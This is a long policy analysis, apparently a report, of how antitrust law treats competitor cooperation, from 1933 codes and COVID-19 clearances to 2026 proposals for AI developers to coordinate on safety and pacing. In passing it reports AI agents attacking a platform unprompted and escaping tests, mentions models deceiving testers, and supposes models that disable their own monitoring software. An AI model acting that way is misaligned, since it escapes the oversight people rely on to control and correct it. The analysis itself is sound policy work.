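The main cost of complying was the higher wages that every code required. Penalties for violating a code included fines or prison and the loss of the Blue Eagle, an emblem that showed customers a company was obeying its code. The government urged shoppers to boycott businesses without the emblem.

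Suppose a shoemaker earns $10,000 under the code after paying the higher wages, and could earn $13,000 by cheating. Getting caught would cost it $6,000. If it thinks the chance of punishment is 60 per cent, the expected penalty is $3,600, so cheating is worth $9,400 and the shoemaker obeys. If it later decides the chance is 20 per cent, cheating is worth $11,800, so it cheats. Taylor and Klein argue that companies overestimated the risk at first, then lowered their estimates in 1934 and began cheating as they saw early cheats go unpunished. The Act was already failing when the Supreme Court struck it down in 1935.

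*An Anatomy of a Cartel* supports the critics on one point, because the companies used official permission to restrict competition. Its support for the fear that cooperation will persist is less clear, because the companies began undercutting each other again once they stopped expecting punishment. However, cheating also let them avoid paying the higher wages, and companies that learn to collude in a pandemic would not have that extra reason to cheat.

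Collusion can be hard to measure, and an investigator who looks only at the margin between prices and costs may miss it. *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?* (2014) used data on individual macaroni factories and found no change in margins after the Act passed. But prices reacted less to changes in cost, moved closer together and changed more slowly, which suggests that the makers were competing less.

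The 1933 codes are a much stronger argument against broad exemptions than against DOJ's 2020 letters. The letters did not let companies set prices together, and officials had about nine months to study six requests, whereas officials in 1933 had six weeks to study hundreds of codes.

### The authorities' defence

In defence of emergency clearance, competition authorities can cite the small number of projects, the narrow terms and the presence of officials. The first two are well documented. The International Competition Network found that guidelines around the world required cooperation to be temporary, and that authorities typically did not allow companies to fix prices or cut output.

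Supervision was uneven. A BARDA official attended every discussion among the plasma companies, and DOJ lawyers attended many Airbridge meetings. But FEMA could not confirm where much of the equipment went, and the British groceries order let supermarkets talk without an official present. The CMA recognised that the exclusion orders could enable unacceptable collusion, and that the risk to consumers would grow the longer they lasted.

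Australia's regulator, the ACCC, was the most positive about its own work. The network's review calls interim authorisations "of great benefit" because companies could start quickly while the ACCC set conditions and kept the power to revoke its permission. This is plausible, but the authorities were reviewing themselves. Most of the review describes the conditions they set, and much less covers whether companies followed them.

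### Why so few companies asked

By 19 June 2020, 34 competition authorities had published guidance on cooperation during the pandemic, and authorities in 12 jurisdictions had expressly permitted companies to cooperate, according to a count by the law firm BCLP. The United States cleared only six projects by letter, and the European Commission two.

One explanation is that most companies did not need a letter. Two hospitals that wanted to buy masks together could rely on guidance from the 1990s. *COVID-19 and Competition Law*, a review by the law firm A&L Goodbody, concluded that the basic rules had stayed largely the same and had proved flexible enough. The Commission also gave much of its advice orally, so its two letters understate how many companies it helped.

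Another possibility is that a letter was worth too little. It did not stop customers from suing, and a company had to publish its plans to get one. If so, more companies should have applied where protection was stronger. There is some support for this in Australia, where an authorisation blocks private claims. The network's review lists authorisations there in 11 areas, including banks, airlines, hospitals and mining, although Australia's economy is far smaller than America's.

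The comparison is imperfect because Australian law may have given companies more need to seek clearance. British dairy companies also had strong protection but made little use of it, and the public register has only two numbered entries for them. They may have found few things worth doing together. This would follow from Ormosi and Stephan's argument, since supermarkets that can trade surplus stock have less need for a joint plan.

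These explanations call for different remedies. If the law was clear enough, better publicity for existing guidance would suffice, but if companies stayed away because they feared lawsuits, they needed something closer to an exemption. We can't tell from the number of requests which explanation is right. A survey of companies that considered cooperating but decided against it would be more useful, because DOJ's published letters cover only those that went ahead.

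### The missing comparison

Authorities in most large economies relaxed their approach to antitrust within a few weeks of each other, which left few economies to serve as a control group. This limits what economists can learn from the relaxation, though Schinkel and d'Ailly called it a "remarkable field experiment" that could teach them a good deal about cartels in the public interest.

Researchers could compare products made with and without coordination in the same country. Suppose supplies of a sedative rose by 40 per cent after its makers began to coordinate, while supplies of a similar drug rose by 35 per cent without coordination. Coordination might then explain the extra five percentage points. But companies were most likely to seek clearance where the shortage was worst. If a drug's ingredients were almost impossible to find, its makers might coordinate well and still produce less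 than the makers of a drug with easily available ingredients, and the comparison would make clearance look harmful.

Economists could look for lasting harm by applying the tests from the macaroni study to medical gloves. They would check whether the Airbridge distributors' prices moved closer together or reacted less to costs after 2020, and whether smaller distributors' prices did the same. They would need price records from before and after the airlift, but FEMA did not require the distributors to report even the prices they charged during it.

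## What have AI companies asked for, and what have enforcers answered?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that rival AI developers could have certain conversations about safety. OpenAI replied that it did not need to wait for a waiver. Within a week, the chairman of the FTC had said everyone should be suspicious of such requests, and the head of DOJ's Antitrust Division had offered to meet with the companies. Four customers had also sued Anthropic and three of its rivals, alleging that they had agreed to slow down.

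In 2020, the medical distributors sent DOJ a list of participants and tasks. Amodei made his request in a public essay about the future of AI, which gave officials much less to assess.

### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their own successors, which he feared could outpace people's ability to control them. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

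He proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

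The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination was "legally challenging". According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he thought it would help if the US government mediated the companies' discussions or at least enabled them. The government could enable them without taking part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

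That phrase could cover very different conversations. Two developers might compare ways of keeping an agent inside its test environment, or they might discuss delaying the release of more capable models until next summer. The first conversation probably needs no waiver. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, interpreted Amodei as asking for permission to have the second kind, about joint limits on the pace of development. That interpretation fits Amodei's second step better. But a waiver for conversations might not protect a resulting agreement.

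It is also unclear who could issue such a waiver. DOJ and the FTC can promise not to sue, but they cannot create a new exemption by interpreting the law, as Mondaq pointed out in a discussion of the FTC's 2025 policy statement on workers. Customers could therefore still sue. To block those suits, the companies would need a new statute or a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. The Act's antitrust defence works only if officials actively supervise the companies, so it doesn't suit a plan in which the government stays out of the discussions.

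In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that passing laws takes time and that companies should meanwhile work together voluntarily to set standards. A DOJ letter might come quickly enough for this voluntary work.

### OpenAI starts without a waiver

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself. But on 14 September he wrote that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver to let the three companies discuss safety, The Indian Express reported. Lehane compared the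 work to airlines cooperating on safety, according to the Argentine news outlet Perfil.

OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than this suggests. Lehane was defending talks about safety, while Amodei also wanted developers to agree on limits to their progress. A lawyer could reasonably approve the talks but warn against agreeing on limits. It is unclear whether the three companies' discussions in those weeks went beyond safety to such limits.

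Any developer can slow down on its own without asking for permission. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that OpenAI paused part of its training after the July attack. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals that don't. British supermarkets had a similar problem with purchase limits in March 2020, before ministers changed the law for them.

### Suspicion of an exemption

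Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded on 15 September at Georgetown University. When companies ask Washington for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, he said, "all of my alarm bells go off". He accused them of seeking barriers that would protect them from new competitors. Mondaq quotes him as saying the same month that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". At Georgetown, Ferguson did not name Anthropic, and he said that he was giving his personal opinion and that President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

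His argument depends on the combination. Suppose Congress makes every developer of powerful models pay for outside audits and also lets the existing developers agree on how fast to improve. A start-up that can't afford the audits stays out of the market, and the established companies no longer have to race each other. Without the audits, those companies would find it harder to exploit an agreement to slow down, because a newcomer could offer a better model. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Townhall opinion column, argues that a large company can absorb the cost of audits much more easily than a start-up can.

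David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was harsher. On 18 September he told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Some members of Congress also had doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

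Gomez's company, Cohere, competes with the companies he criticised, so he has an interest in the outcome. Still, smaller American distributors had a similar complaint in 2020, when FEMA gave six large companies free air freight. Developers that wanted DOJ's approval could answer Gomez by letting Cohere join, as Medicines for Europe let other drug makers join.

Two leading enforcers from the Biden administration also opposed an exemption, though they were friendlier to safety work. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, thought existing law could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of DOJ's Antitrust Division, said genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the antitrust laws don't prohibit it. He may be right, but that doesn't help a company decide whether its own plan counts as genuine. The main document that explained how to decide was the 2000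 guidelines, which the FTC voted to withdraw while Khan was chair.

President Trump's attitude matters because his administration would have to sponsor any voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. In September, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", Tom's Hardware reported. Amodei later wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration therefore seems willing to support some safety measures, but backing outside evaluators is a much smaller step than sponsoring a slowdown.

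### Woodward's offer and the 2014 statement

Stanley Woodward, the third-ranking official at DOJ and head of its Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. At an event in New York on 17 September, he said that anyone from a leading AI laboratory who wanted to discuss a concern "would get a meeting". Nobody had asked for a meeting by then. He also said the administration was considering whether to update its antitrust guidance on cybersecurity to address threats from AI.

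On 10 April 2014, DOJ and the FTC issued the guidance, their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, to reassure companies that were nervous about warning competitors of attacks. The agencies concluded that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

The statement covers information such as signs that an attack has taken place, patterns that identify a known threat, and defensive measures. For example, if hackers send one bank fake invoices from a particular address, the bank can tell other banks to block that address without revealing what it charges or whom it lends to. The agencies distinguished this kind of warning from information about prices, costs, output, customers or strategic plans. They made much the same distinction in March 2020 between technical know-how and company data.

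The Indian Express reported that several experts cited the 2014 statement in September as evidence that AI companies already had enough freedom. Their case is good when one developer warns others about a weakness in its models, a criminal use of them, or a defence that works. A Mondaq article compares these subjects to ordinary cybersecurity sharing, but places discussions of release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation closer to the legal limit.

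A single incident report can contain both kinds of information. To explain how its agents broke out of a test, OpenAI might have to describe what an unreleased model can do, which would reveal more about its next product to rivals. An updated statement would be especially useful if it included guidance on handling such reports, such as sending the sensitive parts to an outside evaluator. A developer that wanted to agree with rivals on a slower pace would gain little from the update unless the agencies extended it well beyond the exchange of technical warnings.

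### Did the companies approach regulators?

Three weeks after Woodward said nobody had contacted his office, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators. They wanted a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could slow development together.

The two accounts could both be true. The simplest explanation is that the companies made contact after 17 September. They might also have gone to the FTC or another regulator, since Woodward was speaking about DOJ. It is unclear which companies and regulators were involved.

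It is harder to explain why Koenig describes a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown when Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for conversations. The companies may have asked for more in private, or Koenig may have taken a stricter view of what the same request would allow. Either way, the companies seem to have asked for a change in the law. Woodward had invited them to discuss specific concerns, which DOJ could have answered with guidance or a business review letter.

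### Europe's competition chief

Amodei believes that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous by encouraging companies to cut corners. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's competition chief took nearly the opposite position, but also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. A senior American official said enforcers would need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

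The disagreement matters under Article 101 because companies that want an exception must show that their agreement brings a real improvement. In 2020, the Commission could easily see that more sedatives would help patients. An authority whose head thinks competition reduces the danger of AI would be harder to convince that less competition makes AI safer.

Amodei's view is more mixed than his critics suggest. He also wants companies to compete on safety, in what he calls a "race to the top", and Anthropic invited evaluators in without waiting for its rivals. He could accept that competition improves some safety practices and still argue that it pushes everyone to release models too soon.

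### The inquiry into new guidelines

DOJ and the FTC were already considering broader guidance when Amodei wrote his essay. They opened an inquiry into new collaboration guidelines in February 2026, and public comments closed in May, according to AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*. The agencies had not issued replacement guidelines when the article was written, and it is unclear whether they had done so by December.

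Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines and later complained that the decision "left millions of businesses in the dark". He is therefore suspicious of an exemption but not of guidance, which makes his position closer to Woodward's than it appears in coverage of their September remarks.

Anthropic had also said publicly that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". The uncertainty extends even to security work. In April, an article in ProMarket argued that Anthropic's Project Glasswing might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. The project gives a group of companies exclusive access to a powerful Anthropic model to look for security weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A company left out of the group could be worse protected than its rivals, and a safety purpose would not remove that harm.

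New guidelines might not cover the largest developers. The research group ICLE recommended a market-share threshold of 25 per cent for research collaborations, presumably so that smaller projects could go ahead with little antitrust concern. A project involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably exceed that share on most definitions of the market, so those companies would still need an assessment of their particular project, as the medical distributors did.

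### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the developers of all four services (OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* (No. 3:26-cv-10693) want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual paid subscription to one of these services since 12 September.

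The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They are asking for triple damages and an order against joint limits on development speed, computing and training capacity, or release dates. The order would still let each company take safety measures independently. The plaintiffs object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", but not to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

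Even a small loss per customer could worry the companies, because the total damages could be large. If a jury found that slower progress had made each subscription worth $1 a month less, the loss for 10 million subscribers would be $120 million over a year, and triple damages would be $360 million.

The evidence in the Sherman Act complaint is almost entirely public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found that it contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs allege that the companies made and confirmed the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' endorsements as the acceptance. They also cite a July statement in which people at the leading laboratories acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

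Proving an agreement from this evidence may be difficult. When Altman endorsed pacing, he did not say how much OpenAI would slow down, for how long, or on what condition. Executives can support the same idea and still decide separately what to do about it. But the plaintiffs could strengthen their case if the court lets them see the companies' emails about the weeks of safety talks that Lehane described.

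The request for a waiver has become part of the case against the companies. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei asked for one because he knew the plan was legally risky, and that OpenAI showed its intent by going ahead without one. The first argument looks weak, because careful companies often ask about conduct that turns out to be lawful. The five medical distributors asked DOJ about their airlift, and DOJ found nothing to challenge. If courts treated such questions as signs of guilt, companies would have less reason to consult the authorities. The second argument depends on what OpenAI did. Talking to rivals about a security flaw would not show that OpenAI intended to slow its products.

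The plaintiffs' case is about who may decide to slow down, and they do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, himself warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled safety. The case challenges Amodei's second step more directly than accusing him of lying about the risks would.

No court had ruled on the allegations when Arab48 reported on the case on 21 September. The case's progress since then is unclear.

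### Legislation and calls for faster letters

Two months after his first essay, Amodei (2026) put more emphasis on legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

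He also described his second step differently. In September the developers were to coordinate with each other, but in November he wrote of democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. If this meant that the government would set the limits, the antitrust position would change considerably, because a company that obeys a limit set by Congress does not need an agreement with its rivals. Similarly, the medical distributors had less to agree on once FEMA had named the priority areas. The *Buist* plaintiffs apparently would not object to limits set by the government.

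Ferguson's worry about barriers to new competitors would still apply. A law could exempt small developers from the most expensive requirements, but it would then have to define when a small developer becomes powerful enough to need them.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about developers that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and published their answers on 17 November in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them also opposed a formal exemption, though many thought guidance would help. At least one was willing to consider an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated without one or without guidance. The Chamber chose the contributors, so their answers don't measure opinion among antitrust lawyers generally.

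One contributor warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for standards that restricted competition. Another doubted that agencies or courts should weigh safety against lost competition, because the agencies lacked the expertise and companies could then ask them to consider many other social goals. The same contributor preferred guidance to a statute because guidance is easier to change or withdraw. A developer planning its next two years of research might see that as a disadvantage, especially after the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines.

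The contributor who warned about safety as a pretext still thought that "prompt (!)" answers to requests for DOJ business review letters and FTC advisory opinions might help. The agencies offered something close to this in March 2020. It is unclear whether any official has proposed the COVID-19 procedure as a model for AI, or whether any developer had applied for a letter by December 2026. In September, Woodward mentioned a different model, the 2014 statement, which would let companies share warnings without waiting for a reply. DOJ and the FTC could also offer a seven-day review for AI safety projects without a new law, since they created the 2020 procedure in a joint statement. But they would need an application describing a particular project, which Amodei's essays do not provide.

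## Which kinds of AI safety coordination would pass the 2020 tests?

AI developers could probably share incident reports, test each other's models and write common evaluation standards on the terms DOJ accepted in 2020, as long as they kept business plans out of the discussions. An agreement to limit the pace of AI development would probably fail the tests unless the government set the limits. Agreed release thresholds fall in between. These predictions are based on how DOJ treated gloves, hogs and antibodies, since none of its six letters dealt with anything like an AI model.

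### What decided the cases in 2020

The likely effect on output mattered most. The DOJ accepted lower output only when each business decided on its own to cut back, and the European Commission made higher output an explicit condition. British supermarkets could jointly restrict their sales only because ministers had changed the law.

DOJ also looked closely at what rivals would learn about each other, but it allowed some information sharing. The antibody makers could exchange the capacity figures their project needed, but not their costs.

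Only some projects needed government direction. The medical distributors needed it for any joint decision about prices or who would supply whom. The law firm McDermott told clients in *DOJ Issues Antitrust Guidance on Competitor Collaboration to Combat COVID-19* that the agencies would probably look favourably on work the government directed. But the hair braiders got clearance with no government role.

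The emergency, the limited duration and the defined end helped the companies' requests but were not decisive. The emergency let companies use the seven-day procedure and added weight to the benefits they claimed, but DOJ still applied its ordinary legal rules. A short duration lowered the risk to competition, but DOJ accepted the distributors' project without a fixed end date.

AI developers would find it harder than the distributors did to show that there is an emergency. In April 2020, hardly anyone disputed that hospitals were short of protective equipment, but some people, including President Trump, dispute that AI is an emergency. Developers can request an ordinary business review without an emergency, but that review would have no seven-day target.

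### Warnings about incidents and weaknesses

Developers have the best case for passing the 2020 tests when they share reports of incidents and vulnerabilities. A warning about a flaw doesn't reduce anyone's output, and companies can usually write one without revealing prices or product plans. DOJ and the FTC approved of similar exchanges in their 2014 cybersecurity statement.

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of cyber threat information from the antitrust laws. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, sees some merit in the argument that this law already covers some research sharing between AI developers, but he would still prefer an express exemption (*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, 2026). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that the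 law doesn't cover the current AI risks. The answer may depend on the incident. An attempt to steal a model through a hacked account looks like an ordinary cyber threat, but a model that deceives its testers may not. The law's future is also uncertain, because as of June 2026 Congress had stalled over a long-term renewal (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

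Developers seem to be more cautious than the law requires. One example is distillation, in which a company copies the abilities of a rival's model by training a model on its answers. American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Investigators could spot it sooner if developers compared suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of use. Yet Chris Meserole, who heads the industry's Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members careful about even discussing how to identify distillation. He said they had not discussed how to counter it, Just Security reports.

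In April, however, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying. The two accounts are compatible if the companies were comparing warning signs without agreeing on a response. It would be sensible to stop there, because each developer could still decide for itself whether to close a suspicious account. If developers agreed to cut off the same customers, they might face a claim that they had organised a boycott.

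It is hard to know how much of this caution comes from antitrust law. Much of the evidence comes from the industry and from people who want to change the law. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from coordinating.

### Testing each other's unreleased models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) describes the tests and suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. Each company also had a commercial reason to withhold its unreleased models, since testing them would show a rival what it would soon have to compete with.

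Coordination on unreleased models has the greatest safety benefit, because a developer can still fix a fault before customers are exposed to it. The closest comparison from 2020 is the antibody makers' exchange of capacity figures, which were also sensitive but limited to what the project needed.

Developers could apply the same limit by having an outside evaluator test all the models and tell each company about dangerous behaviour, but not about a rival's coding scores or planned release date. If engineers from rival companies have to work on a model directly, their employers could keep them out of product planning for a few months. The German competition authority had a similar rule for people who negotiated over car suppliers.

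The National Cooperative Research and Production Act could also help. According to Felstead, the Act's definition of a joint venture includes testing prototypes and exchanging research information, so the parties to a well-drafted testing agreement might face ordinary instead of triple damages.

### Common evaluation standards

Developers can agree on how to measure a danger without agreeing on when each company may sell its product. For example, they could agree on 200 questions that test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Each company could run the test and decide for itself what to do about the result. This resembles the plasma companies' work on common quality rules, which DOJ cleared.

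Felstead notes that courts apply the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards. One of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought such an organisation might deal with AI safety under existing law.

The main risk is to companies that have no say in the standard. AI Central argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether a competitor's model can pass it. The cost of testing can also hurt rivals. If the test takes $5 million of computing time, a large developer will hardly notice, but a start-up may have to delay its product. An open process with published tests would reduce this risk, especially if small developers could get help with the cost.

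### Agreed release thresholds

A release threshold links a test result to a decision about the product. For example, developers might agree that a model able to break into more than 20 per cent of a set of test computers needs certain safeguards before release.

The legal risk depends on whether the companies recommend this or promise it to each other. A recommendation would resemble the hair braiders' advice, since each company could choose whether to follow it. But the braiders' association was too small to control its market. If the leading developers all follow a recommendation within a week of meeting to discuss it, a plaintiff will argue that they had agreed to it.

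If developers promise each other not to release a model that reaches the threshold until it has the required safeguards, they are jointly restricting sales. This is milder than a pause because a developer that builds the safeguards quickly can release its model before its rivals. The companies therefore still compete on speed and have a reason to get better at safety. DOJ might accept such a promise if the threshold were objective and an outside body judged the results, but its 2020 letters don't go that far.

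| Coordination | Effect on output | What rivals could learn | Likely result under the 2020 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and vulnerability reports | None, or more reliable products | Technical flaws, and perhaps hints about unreleased models | Pass, if business plans stay out |
| Joint testing of unreleased models | Small delay at most | Abilities and timing of a rival's next product | Probably pass with an outside evaluator |
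| Common evaluation standards | Little, unless the tests are too costly for small developers | Test methods | Pass, if the process is open and each company decides how to use the results |
| Agreed release thresholds | Delays models that lack the safeguards | Test results and readiness for release | Uncertain; better as a recommendation than as a promise |
| Pacing agreement | Delays better models for all customers | Training plans and computing capacity | Fail, unless the government sets and supervises the limits |

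### A request from three developers

The 2020 procedure covered only COVID-19, but its checklist can show what an AI request might look like. Suppose three developers discover that their unreleased models have learned to switch off the software that monitors them. They want to share their findings within a week. They also want to pause training of more capable models for three months.

| Question in the 2020 checklist | Sharing findings | Adding a training pause |
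|---|---|---|
| Why is the project necessary? | To fix a dangerous fault before release | To gain time for the fix by delaying other work |
| Who is taking part? | Three developers and an outside evaluator | The same, but their combined market share matters much more |
| Which products does it cover? | The fault, the tests that reveal it and possible fixes | Every model above an agreed level of ability |
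| How long will it last, and where? | 30 days, for research teams in the United States | Three months or until the fault is fixed, with effects on customers worldwide |
| What have the companies agreed? | To keep the findings confidential and use them only for safety | Not to train certain models, and to let someone check |
| Who are the main customers? | Businesses and individuals, who lose nothing | The same customers, who wait longer for better models |
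| How important are other suppliers? | They could receive the fix as well | They might overtake the three, or be too weak to replace them |

This is a strong request without the pause. The developers could make promises like those of the medical distributors, agreeing not to discuss prices, customers or release dates and not to use the findings in product planning. They would send their detailed logs only to the evaluator, which would remove anything that reveals unrelated abilities.

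A DOJ letter might still come too late, because the seven days started only once DOJ had all the information. The developers would do better to share the technical warning immediately, relying on the 2014 statement and their lawyers' advice. They could then ask DOJ only about anything more sensitive, though DOJ would again have to accept a request about work already under way.

The developers would also have to ask DOJ to delay publishing parts of their request, because instructions for switching off a monitor could help an attacker.

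Only the public purpose stays roughly the same once the developers add a pause. The question about other suppliers is the hardest to answer. If other developers can soon offer equally capable models, customers lose little, but the pause also does little for safety because the dangerous work continues elsewhere. If nobody else can match the three developers, the pause may reduce the danger, but customers have no comparable alternative. Stronger evidence that a pause would work is therefore also stronger evidence that it would restrict competition. DOJ did not face this conflict with the distributors, because supplying more gloves helped both patients and competition.

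The end date is also harder to set. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Felstead points out that features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments and compliance checks, also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

### The case against a pacing agreement

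The Supreme Court normally treats an agreement between competitors to limit output as a per se violation. Felstead applies this rule to a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, that developer stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the developers commit themselves:

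- If each decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
- If they sign a contract with each other, a court may well condemn it as an output restriction without hearing about safety.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, they have a better argument, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If a law requires the pause, they do not violate antitrust law by obeying it.

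Even if a court applied the rule of reason, the developers would have to address *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned its members from competitive bidding. It argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so an industry could not justify restricting it by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its own field.

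Developers who say that racing each other makes AI unsafe make a very similar argument. Felstead suggests that courts might be more sympathetic to them because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. The size of the danger is a real difference, but the effect on outsiders is a smaller one, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The Court did not suggest that a large enough danger would change its answer.

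One expert told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the decision arguably prevents agencies, too, from weighing safety against lost competition. DOJ can always decline to sue, but it would have little legal support for a letter stating that a pause was lawful because it made AI safer. The 2020 letters don't provide that support, because the public health benefits DOJ counted came from larger supplies of masks and medicines, which are ordinary benefits to customers.

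### Could a pause protect output?

Supporters of a pause can try to avoid the engineers' mistake by arguing that it would increase output, not that it would improve safety. They could say that a serious accident might lead governments to shut down AI services or frighten customers away, so a short pause that prevented one would leave customers with more AI over the following years. DOJ accepted similar reasoning about hair salons that took fewer customers so they could reopen.

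Some evidence suggests that danger can reduce the supply of AI. Just Security reports that the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models for 18 days because of concerns about their abilities. OpenAI also interrupted its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

It is hard to prove that a particular pause would prevent a larger loss. Suppose a three-month pause costs customers $2 billion in delayed improvements, and an accident would cost them $40 billion in lost services. The pause is worthwhile for them if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 5 percentage points. No court has a reliable way to decide whether the reduction would be 10 points or a tenth of a point. The hair braiders did not have to predict a rare disaster, because the pandemic had already closed salons.

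The argument is therefore most convincing for a danger that developers have already seen, such as an agent that repeatedly escapes from its test environment. If companies justified a general slowdown by what future models might do, a judge could reasonably conclude that they had merely restated the engineers' defence in economic terms.

### Could a pause be part of lawful joint work?

Lawyers call a restriction ancillary when it is subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Courts judge such restrictions under the rule of reason. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), two retailers had built stores next to each other and agreed not to sell certain of each other's products. A federal appeals court held that the rule of reason is the norm when cooperation "contributes to productivity through integration of efforts", as Felstead quotes it.

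This could justify some short pauses. Suppose the three developers spend two weeks testing their unreleased models together. If one of them keeps training its model during the test, the results no longer describe the model it will release. An agreement to leave the tested versions unchanged until the test ends is therefore part of the test. The developers could still train other models and release them at any time.

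The three-month halt, by contrast, is not ancillary, because the joint test can go ahead without it. Attaching a long pause to a small research project does not change this, just as sharing a lorry would not justify two glove distributors dividing a state between them.

Even an ancillary pause might lack the protection against triple damages that Congress gives to joint research. According to Felstead, the law excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress allow restrictions linked to specific dangers, subject to a time limit and review.

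Under current law, the opponents have the better argument about a general pacing agreement. The supporters have a good argument for brief freezes needed for a joint test, and may have one for responses to a danger the companies can document.

### Would a government order solve the problem?

A binding order would solve most of the antitrust problem, but encouragement from officials would not. Felstead writes that if a statute required developers to stop at certain levels of capability, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. Each company would be following the law, whatever its rivals did.

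An agency would have to set the length and scope of a training pause itself, and supervise it, to protect the developers from antitrust liability. Hosting the meetings where developers agreed on how long to stop training would not be enough, just as USDA's choice of culling sites would probably not have protected an agreement on how many hogs to cull.

Government review of new models before release is a simpler example. Just Security reports that a recent executive order asks developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to examine a new model. If three developers agreed among themselves to allow 90 days, they would be jointly delaying their products, but they would need no such agreement if the government required 90 days from each of them.

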